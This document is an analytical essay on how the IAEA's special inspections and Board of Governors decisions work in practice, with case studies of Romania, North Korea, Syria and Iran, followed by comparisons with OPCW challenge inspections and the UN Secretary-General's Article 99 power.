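The IAEA Director General can ask to inspect a place that a state has never mentioned, on grounds much looser than the definition of a PHEIC, but needs the state's agreement to get in. If the state refuses, he has to go to the Board of Governors. WHO's Director-General, by contrast, can declare an emergency over a government's objection but cannot send anyone in to look. The IAEA has hardly used its power. In *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (2010), Olli Heinonen, who had run the agency's safeguards department, counted two attempts in forty years. Romania had asked for the inspection itself, while North Korea refused and gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

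### What routine inspectors see

The NPT, in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. Their safeguards agreements follow the IAEA's model, *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*. In routine inspections, inspectors check a state's reports against the records at each plant and measure the material there. They may visit only "strategic points" agreed in advance, and the IAEA must keep their visits to the minimum it needs. Most reactors are limited to 50 inspector-days a year, and a site with very little material to one visit a year. Inspectors give a week's notice, or 24 hours where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, though they can make some visits unannounced. The state can also reject individual inspectors.

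These rules suit checking a state's nuclear material against its records, but they are not much help in finding a building that the government has left off its declaration.

### Inadequate information

Paragraph 73 of the model agreement allows a special inspection in two situations. The first is when the IAEA wants to verify a special report from the state, filed for instance because the state may have lost nuclear material. The second is when the IAEA considers that the information it has from the state, including explanations and the results of routine inspections, "is not adequate" for it to do its job. An inspection is special if it exceeds the routine number of visits or covers places or information not open to routine inspectors. An extra visit to an ordinary fuel plant could therefore qualify, as could a visit to a military compound.

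This is a low threshold, since the IAEA does not have to suspect that anyone is building a bomb or consult a committee of experts. The paragraph gives the power to "the Agency" and does not mention the Director General. In practice he makes the request because he runs the inspectorate, but a Board majority could presumably tell him to drop it.

The difficulty is in paragraph 77, which requires the IAEA and the state to consult "forthwith", after which the IAEA "may obtain access in agreement with the State" to additional places or information. These talks have no deadline, whereas WHO's is 48 hours. There is also no minimum notice, as the British minister Tim Eggar told Parliament (Hansard, 1992). Inspectors could therefore enter the next morning if the government is willing, but an unwilling one could prolong the consultations for months.

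Article XII of the IAEA's Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", but only as far as is relevant to the particular arrangement with a state. For an NPT member, that arrangement is the safeguards agreement, whose paragraph 77 requires the state's consent to the additional access. A lawyer for the IAEA could argue that the agreement covers all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not, so a state that withholds its consent without good reason is breaking its promise to cooperate. That seems right to me as a reading of the state's duty, but inspectors still could not enter without the state's consent.

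### After a refusal

Paragraph 77 provides two ways to settle a disagreement over access. Under the ordinary one, the state can ask the Board to consider the question, and either side can then take it to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose the third. If either step takes longer than 30 days, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment, so two months could pass before the tribunal exists.

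The other way is paragraph 18 of the IAEA rules, which lets the Board decide, "upon report of the Director General", that some action by the state is "essential and urgent" to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The Board can then call on the state to act without delay, even if arbitration is under way.

If the state still refuses, the Board can find under paragraph 19 that the IAEA "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion, and report the state to the Security Council. The Board does not need proof that any material is missing, but it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The state cannot take the finding to arbitration. A Director General's request for a special inspection may therefore be useful even if inspectors are not let in, because the Board can act on a clear refusal.

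### Iraq and the Board's decision of 1992

Before the 1990s, many governments thought the IAEA's job was to check what states had declared. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1997), some did not want it going on "fishing expeditions" for anything else and were uneasy about its using other countries' intelligence. Leslie Thorne, a British inspector, told the Los Angeles Times that if he had hinted at getting information from an intelligence agency, "my neck would have been wrung".

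The case of Iraq changed opinion on IAEA inspections. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had a safeguards agreement, and inspectors had been visiting its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq also had a secret weapons program with about 20,000 staff, which had cost $10 billion to $15 billion, according to the Washington Institute. The institute blames the IAEA's lack of any right to inspect undeclared sites. In practice the agency kept to declared sites, but paragraph 73 of the model safeguards agreement had allowed it to request wider access since the early 1970s. The IAEA had no information about where to look and little encouragement to find out.

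In December 1991 Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, proposed to the Board that it start using special inspections and set up an office to collect information about hidden activities. The British prime minister, John Major, backed him but pointed out that the IAEA could not exercise its right to special inspections without information pointing to such activities (Hansard, 1991).

The Board reached its decision in February 1992, after long consultations among regional groups. According to Blix's report to the General Conference, the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992), the Board reaffirmed the IAEA's right to make special inspections "when necessary and appropriate" and to have access to additional information and locations. The Board expected special inspections to happen only "on rare occasions".

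The Board created no new power and did not change paragraph 77 or the need for the state's agreement. But some members interpreted the decision broadly. According to the IAEA record, one delegate to that year's General Conference said the Board had confirmed the authority to inspect "wherever there were indications" of undeclared material or activities. Heinonen complains that others took "rare" to mean that special inspections were good in theory but never had to be used. He argues that they should be rare only because most states cooperate. The wording of Blix's report supports him, since it anticipates that special inspections will be rare but does not require them to be.

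### Romania asks, North Korea refuses

The first special inspection came within three months. On 29 April 1992 Romania's new government sent the IAEA a special report and asked for an inspection, having discovered that scientists under the Ceaușescu dictatorship had secretly done laboratory research on separating plutonium. Inspectors confirmed that the experiments had taken place in December 1985 and had yielded about 100 milligrams. Blix described the case in a letter that forms part of the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992). He reported to the Board on 17 June, and the Board thanked the Romanian government and informed the Security Council without asking it to do anything. (Heinonen's account puts the request in May and the report in September, but Blix's letter dates from that July and is the better source.)

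In Romania, where the government wanted a special inspection, the IAEA finished it in seven weeks. The case was easy because the people who had broken the rules were no longer in power.

The real test of this power was North Korea, which joined the NPT in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams. The IAEA's samples suggested that it had done so several times and might have more than it declared. American satellite photographs showed what looked like two stores for the separation waste at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Samples of that waste could have helped to show how much plutonium North Korea had made.

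On 9 February 1993 Blix asked for a special inspection of the two sites. North Korea said the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear program, and accused the IAEA of working from American intelligence. Blix took the matter to the Board and showed its members the photographs. On 25 February the Board declared access "essential and urgent", the words of paragraph 18, and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea gave the three months' notice required to leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and voted 28 to 2, with 4 abstentions, to report it to the Security Council. China and Libya voted against.

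The procedure worked quickly, taking 51 days from request to referral, about as long as the whole Romanian case, but it did not get anyone into the two sites. In May the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider, without imposing sanctions, and in June North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, the inspection was to wait until much of the work on two promised power reactors was complete, a stage the project never reached. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009.

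Blaming Blix's request for North Korea's nuclear weapons would be unfair, because the country had already separated the plutonium that worried him. Without the request, the IAEA would have had to keep inspecting a state whose accounts it did not believe. But later officials could see that seeking a special inspection might lead a state to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that the Security Council might do little about it.

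### Syria, where nobody asked

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The following April the United States said the building had been a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and they found uranium particles that did not match anything Syria had declared. Syria said the building had been an ordinary military one, and it refused further visits there and to three other places that might have been connected with it. In November 2008 the IAEA reported that satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers at those three places shortly after it had asked to see them.

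Paragraph 73 seems to fit this case very well. Syria's explanations were plainly inadequate, and no other agreement gave inspectors access to undeclared places there. Heinonen, who had left the agency a few months earlier, argued in November 2010 that the IAEA should use a special inspection whenever it reached an impasse, and that its reluctance was damaging its credibility and the Board's. Neither Mohamed ElBaradei, Director General until late 2009, nor his successor, Yukiya Amano, asked for one.

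Amano instead concluded in May 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. On 9 June the Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. Only 17 of the Board's 35 members voted in favor. Six, including Russia and China, voted against, and 11 abstained.

That vote arguably supports the two Directors General's decisions not to request a special inspection. Fewer than half the members backed a finding of non-compliance, so a request in 2008 or 2009 might have had just as little support. If a Director General made a request and the Board rejected it, states suspected of violations in the future would learn that they could safely refuse inspections. The vote also showed that the Board can find a breach without a special inspection, so no one is legally required to request one first.

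But the delay gave Syria more than three years without a formal demand to answer, and evidence that has been trucked away is hard to recover. A request in mid-2008 would at least have made Syria accept or refuse while the uranium particles were still in the news, though I doubt that Syria would have let the inspectors in.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA has had less reason to ask for special inspections since 1997, when the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, a second agreement that a state may sign in addition to its safeguards agreement. States with a protocol have to declare much more, including the purpose of each building near a declared facility, their uranium mines and some of their nuclear exports and imports (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Inspectors can visit these places, usually at 24 hours' notice. Under the protocol, they may not check the declarations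 "mechanistically or systematically", but they may visit places on a nuclear site selectively to make sure there is no undeclared material, according to *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, training material from PNNL, an American national laboratory. They can also ask to take environmental samples at a location of their choosing elsewhere in the country.

For most purposes, complementary access under the Additional Protocol is a better tool than a special inspection. The IAEA does not have to announce that a state's information is inadequate, so a government can let inspectors in without seeming to admit wrongdoing. About 140 states have an Additional Protocol in force. Heinonen notes that the agency could have invoked a special inspection in South Korea and Libya, which had both failed to report nuclear work, but did not need to because the governments gave it the access it wanted.

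The protocol is voluntary, though, and a government with something to hide has a reason not to sign. North Korea never had one, and neither did Syria in 2008. Iran applied its protocol for a few years without ratifying it and stopped in February 2021. In such countries, a special inspection remains the IAEA's only legal way to enter a place the state has not declared, unless the government volunteers access.

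A protocol also doesn't stop a state from stalling. The IAEA asked for access to Marivan, a site in Iran where it suspected past explosives tests, while Iran was still applying the protocol. Iran let inspectors in only in August 2020, two months after the Board had called on it to comply. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) reports that Iran razed part of the site after the first request in 2019 and later demolished a control bunker that inspectors had not been able to enter. The inspectors still found man-made uranium particles, so late access was useful, but any procedure that begins with a request gives the state time to demolish parts of a site before inspectors arrive.

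### Iran, and whether to revive the power

The IAEA has had no access to Iran's most important nuclear sites since Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. It had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026). After a second war began on 28 February 2026, the agency stopped all verification work in the country, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026).

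If any state's information is inadequate, Iran's is, but the prominent proposals have been for measures other than a special inspection. Albright and colleagues wanted the Board to refer Iran to the Security Council. Ben Taleblu (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington research institute, wants Iran to apply the Additional Protocol and give early notice of new facilities. The Institute for Science and International Security asked the Board to make the IAEA report more of what it knows. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi pressed for immediate access at a Security Council meeting in October.

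A request for a special inspection would add little legally. Paragraph 18 requires a report from the Director General but no such request, and the Board has already used the paragraph's wording on Iran, calling information and access "essential and urgent" in November 2022 and again in June 2026, as Newsday reported. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, points out in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025) that Iran also owes the agency a special report on any possible loss of nuclear material. If Iran filed one, the agency would have separate grounds for a special inspection under paragraph 73.

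Iran replies that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime, but the model it follows has one that could apply. Paragraph 76(d) covers "unusual circumstances" in which a state needs to limit access for longer, and it requires the state and the IAEA to agree promptly on arrangements that still let the agency do its work. The bombing of a nuclear plant is surely an unusual circumstance, but the paragraph only gives Iran a reason to negotiate limits and does not allow it to shut inspectors out. At the end of November 2026 Iran was still refusing the IAEA's inspection demands, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026).

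A government that turns away routine inspectors will not admit special ones, so Iran is a poor place to revive special inspections now. They would be more useful in a state that still admits routine inspectors, has no Additional Protocol and can't explain a discrepancy. Even there, Heinonen's argument for using them must account for North Korea, where the IAEA asked to inspect two sites and nearly lost access to the rest.

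Making special inspections more common may lower the risk of refusal. Paragraph 73 covers extra visits to declared plants, and a Director General could request them over small discrepancies in nuclear material accounts, in several countries, long before a crisis. Governments would get used to agreeing, and a refusal would look odd. However, some states would resent the requests, including some Board members whose support the Director General would need in a real emergency. If Iran ever readmits routine inspectors, the IAEA will need access to tunnels and rubble that are not on any list of strategic points, and paragraph 73 would then be worth trying.

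## How the IAEA Board decides what follows

The IAEA's Director General can tell governments that a state has refused inspectors or cannot account for its uranium, but only the Board of Governors can decide that the state has broken its safeguards agreement or refer it to the UN Security Council. The Board has 35 voting member states, and the Director General has no vote. It has referred Iran to the Council twice, in February 2006 and September 2026, both times after its members had known about the problem for years.

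### From the inspector to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, when inspectors report non-compliance, meaning a breach of a state's safeguards obligations, the Director General "shall thereupon transmit the report" to the Board. The Board is required to act only on non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and it must report that to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state persists, the Board can ask the General Conference to suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country.

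Paragraph 19 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), gives the Board more discretion than the Statute does. Under paragraph 19, the Board "may" report a state when the IAEA cannot rule out diversion, whereas the Statute uses "shall".

*More Iranian Safeguards Violations*, a blog post from New Paradigms Forum, argues that the word "shall" in Article XII.C makes reporting mandatory. An article from the Arms Control Association, an American research group, gives the Board more discretion, describing it as a political body that decides whether a failure amounts to non-compliance and when to report it. The two readings can be reconciled because the Board must report non-compliance once it has found it, but nothing forces it to make that finding, and Article XII.C sets no deadline for the report.

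Article III.B.4 of the Statute offers another route by requiring "the Agency" to notify the Security Council of questions within the Council's competence. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, suggests that it could be used when suspicions are strong but proof is incomplete. The article does not specify who acts for the Agency, so a bold Director General might claim the right to write to the Council himself. But he works under the Board's control, and past Directors General waited to be asked. In April 1993 Blix reported North Korea "on behalf of the Board", as he said in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993).

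### One vote each and no veto

Each Board member has one vote, and a simple majority of those present and voting decides everything except the budget and questions the Board singles out. At least 24 members must be present. Article VI of the Statute, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), sets these rules. Abstentions do not count as votes, so a government that abstains to avoid taking sides makes a resolution easier to pass. This is why the 2011 finding against Syria could pass with 17 of 34 participating members in favor.

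The outgoing Board designates 13 members for one-year terms, and the leading nuclear states return every year. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, mostly by regional quota: five seats for Latin America, four each for Africa and Western Europe, three for Eastern Europe, and fewer for each part of Asia. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces this formula to bargaining in 1956, when Israel complained that no major organization used "so tortuous a method" to choose its governing body. India feared that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board. Members approved an enlargement in 1999, but it has not taken effect because fewer than two-thirds of all members have accepted it.

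The permanent members of the Security Council all sit on the Board, but none has a veto there. Russia and China can lose a vote on the Board and still block any action in the Security Council.

### What the Director General still controls

Under the Statute, the Director General simply passes on what the inspectors find, but Findlay describes him as having a good deal of say in practice over whether the Board hears of a problem. Inspectors first try to clear up a discrepancy with the plant's operator or the national authorities. They refer what they cannot settle to the head of the safeguards department, who sends the Director General a monthly list. Before deciding whether to report, the Director General can call in the country's ambassador, write to a minister or visit the country himself, as Mohamed ElBaradei did with Libya.

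Findlay sees good reasons for this. An honest mistake need not become a public accusation, and the IAEA avoids embarrassment if its own staff are wrong. But Board members cannot vote on something they have not heard about. They do get a report each June on safeguards in every country, and they can demand one on a particular country, as they did for Iran in November 2024.

The Director General also chooses the wording of reports. ElBaradei once asked colleagues for "less sensational terminology" to describe forged documents about uranium sales from Niger to Iraq. Since 2003, IAEA staff have not felt bound to use the term "non-compliance" in their reports, which leaves the Board to decide whether a state has complied. Findlay approves of this change. As a result of it, diplomats and lawyers have to read the reports very closely. Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013),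 for example, pointed out an addition to one footnote about the IAEA's legal authority to look for undeclared material.

The Director General also decides when a question counts as answered. USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* reports that an investigation into uranium traces began with three locations and that two were still unresolved when the Board censured Iran in June 2024. Once he closes a question, the Board will find it much harder to base its next resolution on that question.

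The reports are confidential, and paragraph 5 of the model agreement forbids the IAEA to publish what it learns from safeguards except within narrow limits. Yet two news agencies saw the latest report on Iran on 13 November 2026, the day it went to governments. Reuters took its headline, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), from one phrase in the report, so a Director General has to expect that the public will read his wording too.

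Grossi's work on the Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces seized in March 2022, shows how far an agency head can go without a referral. He led a mission across the front line that September and left IAEA staff at the plant. In May 2023 he presented five non-binding principles to the Security Council, including that nobody should fire at or from the plant or keep heavy weapons there. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *IAEA Board of Governors* (2024) records that he described this to the Board the next month as a "step in the right direction". He needed both armies' cooperation to reach the plant, which gave him a strong reason not to blame either by name.

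### Iran, 2002 to 2006

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors visited in February 2003, and ElBaradei's reports that year described many years of unreported nuclear work. The United States wanted the Board to refer Iran to the Security Council. In November the Board criticized Iran without making a formal finding, and according to PBS (2003) the United States and Iran both claimed victory. The American ambassador said the Board had "acknowledged Iran's past behavior as non-compliance", while Iran's foreign ministry called the resolution proof of innocence.

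Britain, France and Germany were meanwhile negotiating with Iran, which suspended enrichment. That arrangement broke down in August 2005, when Iran resumed converting uranium. The Board found Iran in non-compliance the next month but put off reporting it to the Security Council. In February 2006, after Iran had restarted enrichment work, the Board voted to send the report, and ElBaradei forwarded the file the same day (letter in UN Security Council, 2006).

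| Date | Board decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Finds non-compliance, postpones the report | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Finds non-compliance, postpones the report | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear program in the following years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), and several imposed sanctions. In June 2010 it also asked the Director General to send it all his reports on safeguards in Iran, according to the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2012). The Board's referral had thus allowed the Director General to report directly to the Council without another Board vote.

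Findlay dislikes the word "referral" because it suggests that the Board has handed a case over to the Security Council. After 2006, both bodies kept working on Iran.

### Iran since June 2025

The Council suspended its sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States left in 2018. The next finding of non-compliance concerned the uranium traces at undeclared sites. The Board asked for a full report on them in November 2024, and the IAEA delivered 22 pages on 31 May 2025, which Albright and colleagues describe. On 12 June the Board found that Iran's "many failures" to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, according to a Reuters story on MyJoyOnline, and Saudi Gazette reports that two members did not vote.

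The Board used all three legal routes in its resolution. It found non-compliance, found that the IAEA could not rule out diversion, and declared that the matter raised questions for the Security Council, but it put off the report to the Council. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in.

UN sanctions on Iran returned that September without a new referral. Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the resolution that endorsed the 2015 deal. It restored the old sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so Russia and China could not veto their return. Russia, China and Iran deny that the sanctions are valid. The sanctions in place at the end of 2026 therefore stem from the 2006 referral.

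In June 2026 the Board demanded access and an account of Iran's enriched uranium but stopped short of a referral, as reported in Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). It took that step on 9 September, against the votes of Russia, China and Niger. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, explains that the 2025 finding had needed this second resolution before it could go to the Council. (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding itself to June 2026, which seems to be a slip.)

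The Council took up the case on 27 October, but Al-Monitor calls the referral largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto any new sanctions. According to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Grossi told the Board in November that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The IAEA should normally check uranium as highly enriched as Iran's every month, but it had not seen the stock for 17 months.

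The IAEA also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran refuses to discuss inspections while the United States threatens further attacks, but says it will resume them once conditions allow.

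### Too political, or too slow?

Russia, China and Iran said in September 2026 that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicizing a technical matter. Iran had made a similar argument about the 2006 referral, claiming that inspectors had never concluded it was in non-compliance. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, rejects this in *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* but admits that the reports' wording caused confusion. Avoiding the word "non-compliance" keeps the staff out of politics, but it also lets an accused state claim that the experts found no violation.

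The law favors the Board here, because paragraph 19 requires only that the Board examine what the Director General has reported, not that the inspectors reach a verdict. In 2026 nobody disputes the main fact, since Iran openly refuses access to the bombed sites. The dispute is about who is to blame. According to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, Iran's ambassador told the Board that holding his country responsible would reverse cause and effect. Inspectors have no special competence to decide whether an attack excuses a state from its obligations.

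Comparing countries strengthens the charge. By Findlay's count, IAEA staff had reported eight states to the Board for violations by 2015, and the Board had found six of them in non-compliance. The exceptions were Egypt and South Korea, whose scientists had secretly enriched a little uranium and separated a little plutonium. The Board reported Libya to the Security Council in 2004, but only for information. Goldschmidt calls the Board's treatment of these cases inconsistent. Scale and cooperation explain some of the difference, because South Korea's experiments were tiny and it opened its laboratories, but its alliance with the United States very likely helped too.

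Lobbying also shapes the Board's votes on Iran, and governments on both sides have interests at stake. Before a vote in November 2025, the resolution's four Western sponsors told the Board that they had "engaged broadly" with members and thanked those that had already promised support (UK government, *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran*, 2025).

Other critics complain of delay. More than two years passed between the Board's criticism of Iran in November 2003 and the first referral, and almost 15 months between the finding of June 2025 and the second. The usual defense is that threatening a referral is more useful in negotiations than making one. This is somewhat persuasive for 2003 to 2005, when Iran suspended enrichment while under that threat. It is less persuasive for 2026, because Iran had by then been bombed twice and was already under the sanctions that a referral might have threatened.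 The Board therefore gained little by waiting, though the delay probably did little harm because the Council was deadlocked.

### Do the Director General's reports decide the vote?

Iran accused Grossi of "partiality" after the strikes of June 2025, according to Alvira's *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*. An opinion article in Common Dreams, *How the US and Israel Used Rafael Grossi to Hijack the IAEA*, claims that his report caused the Board's vote and gave the attackers a pretext. It adds that the IAEA itself had concluded that Iran had no weapons program, but in the report the IAEA said only that it had no credible indications of a current, structured program.

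Grossi did not choose to raise the matter that month, because the Board had ordered the report. Even with the report, 16 of the 35 members did not vote for the resolution. The finding is very unlikely to have caused the war, since Israel could not have planned an air campaign of that size overnight, but it made the war easier to justify.

Still, critics have a point that the Board depends on the Director General, since its formal evidence is whatever he puts before it. The United States can check his account against its own satellites and spies, but states such as Niger and Burkina Faso mostly cannot. His choice of what to emphasize therefore matters most to the states whose votes are least predictable. Grossi's campaign to become UN Secretary-General adds to suspicion about those choices.

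Directors General are also accused of being too soft. In November 2003, ElBaradei reported that there was no evidence so far that Iran's hidden work was connected to a weapons program, and American officials attacked him for it.

### What the division of labor buys and costs

Under these rules, no single official can accuse a state before the Security Council, whether because of bias, bad intelligence or pressure from a powerful government. Leaving the decision to the Board also protects the Director General's working relationship with the accused state. Grossi can ask Iran for access the week after a referral because 23 governments made the decision to refer and he only carried it out.

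The drawback of leaving this decision to the Board is that a majority may decline to act on clear evidence, and a state with enough allies there can hope for that. The Board does not have to explain its inaction. If no government proposes a resolution, there is no vote and no record of which members preferred not to act.

One remedy would be to require the Board to vote within, say, 60 days whenever the Director General reports that he cannot rule out diversion. Findlay warns that the process "cannot be rendered machine-like and automatic", because many cases are ambiguous and diplomacy needs room. A deadline would partly meet his objection, since the Board could still vote either way. But it could force a vote before the resolution's sponsors had a majority, and if the resolution failed, the state would be even less likely to let inspectors in.

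## Who can start emergency action in other organizations

Governments that wanted the IAEA to act on Iran first had to find a majority on its Board, so the case could wait for years. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless its opponents gather enough votes to stop it. The UN Charter and the statute of the Africa CDC let the head of the organization take the first step, as WHO's rules do. The Convention, Charter and Africa CDC procedures are all quick on paper, but their records are very different.

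### Chemical weapons: an inspection that goes ahead by default

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons outright. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that its 193 member states comply. The OPCW has a Director-General and an Executive Council of 41 states.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, declared or undeclared. The requesting state sends its request to the Director-General and the Council at the same time. The Director-General checks that it contains the required information, chooses the inspectors and writes their mandate, which must match the request. He warns the accused state at least 12 hours before the team arrives. He cannot refuse a request that meets the requirements or make one himself.

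The Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of the 41, vote to do so because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The state that requested the inspection and the state to be inspected may not take part. If both sit on the Council, the threshold is still 31, so the inspection goes ahead if any nine of the remaining 39 members vote for it, abstain or are absent.

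An abstention therefore works against the accused state, as it does on the IAEA Board. If governments stay silent to avoid offending either side, the inspection goes ahead. To block it, the accused state would have to persuade 31 governments within 12 hours, when it would be night in some of their capitals.

The accused state must let the inspectors in, whereas a state facing an IAEA special inspection can withhold its agreement. The accused state may still shield equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons, and it can propose other ways to show that it has complied. Access can also take much longer than the 12 hours suggest. The Convention's annex on verification gives the state up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country to open the site, though inspectors can watch the vehicles that leave in the meantime. Afterward the Council considers whether the state broke the Convention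 and whether the accuser abused its right, in which case the accuser may have to pay part of the cost.

### Why nobody has asked for one

By July 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor had any state requested an investigation of alleged use, the Convention's other main procedure. States were still using other means in March 2026, when the UK government accused Russia in the Council of habitually using prohibited chemicals and supported technical help for Ukraine's own investigation.

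The OPCW says that states have preferred missions arranged case by case, and that the formal procedures date from "a different security and political environment", but this doesn't quite explain the preference. The most likely reason is that a government has to come forward as the accuser. A government that requests an inspection must hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state spent those 108 hours cleaning up, the accuser has helped to clear it. The accused state can also respond by requesting an inspection of the accuser's own military sites. The voting rule removes none of these risks. Cuba, for example, accused the United States of breaking the Convention at its base at Guantánamo Bay but never asked for inspectors.

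*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States missed an obvious opportunity to request an inspection after the chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018. The United States and its allies instead bombed Syrian sites a week later, though an inspection would have had a much stronger legal basis. But the American government wanted to punish the attack, and an inspection report would have left punishment to the Security Council, where Russia was protecting Syria.

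Syria's case gives little support to the view that the unused right works as a deterrent. Any member state could have demanded access to undeclared locations there while Assad was in power. Yet in OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), Fernando Arias, who then headed the organization, described 12 years of "obstruction and deception" under the Assad government, which fell in December 2024. With the new government's cooperation, his staff visited four undeclared locations in August 2025 alone.

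Russia and Ukraine, which accuse each other of using chemical weapons, have instead asked the OPCW for technical assistance. OPCW teams made three visits at Ukraine's request and confirmed that CS, a riot control agent that the Convention bans as a method of warfare, was present on the battlefield. Russia made its request in July 2025, and three months later Russia and the OPCW were still exchanging written questions and answers. These visits are useful, but they require an invitation, so they can't reach a laboratory or depot in the accused state.

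Arias told the Council that his staff "cannot initiate any investigation". They could respond to allegations from Sudan by monitoring events from The Hague and passing correspondence to member states. If the Director-General could also request inspections, no government would have to make the request, and he has no military bases for the accused state to inspect in return. But he might also hesitate, because he would still depend on the accused state's cooperation elsewhere and on its allies for money.

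Practical readiness has also suffered. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had given the OPCW no information about radio frequencies its teams could use, although the Convention requires both. A procedure that allows 12 hours' notice works badly if the point of entry has not been settled in advance.

### Article 99 and the letter on Gaza

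Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General "may bring to the attention of the Security Council" any matter that "in his opinion" may threaten international peace and security (UN, 2023). He does not have to meet written criteria, consult the states concerned or ask any experts. The Council's rules of procedure then require its president to call a meeting, but the Council does not have to decide anything.

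Crisis Group's *UN Secretary-General Invokes Article 99 in Letter to Security Council on Gaza* (2023) calls the power "seldom invoked". The best-known early use was in July 1960, when Dag Hammarskjöld asked the Council to meet over the Congo, where Belgian troops had intervened days after independence. The Council authorized a UN force within a day. Secretaries-General have since mostly relied on private talks and ordinary briefings, which raise a crisis without risking a formal appeal that the Council ignores. A Secretary-General who wants a second term also has reason not to offend any permanent member.

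António Guterres invoked Article 99 of the UN Charter on 6 December 2023, 60 days after Hamas attacked Israel. It was the first time he had done so since taking office in 2017. In his letter (UN, 2023), he condemned the attack and demanded the release of the hostages. He also wrote that more than 15,000 people had reportedly died in Gaza since Israel's operation began, that only 14 of 36 hospitals were even partly working, and that the humanitarian system was at "severe risk of collapse". He asked the Security Council to press for a humanitarian ceasefire.

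Guterres used Article 99 to put pressure on a Council that already knew about the war. UN Geneva (2023) reports that the Council had passed a resolution in mid-November calling for humanitarian pauses, after four failed attempts. Guterres adapted the Charter's wording slightly to fit the situation, describing a matter that "may aggravate existing threats" to peace rather than one that may threaten it.

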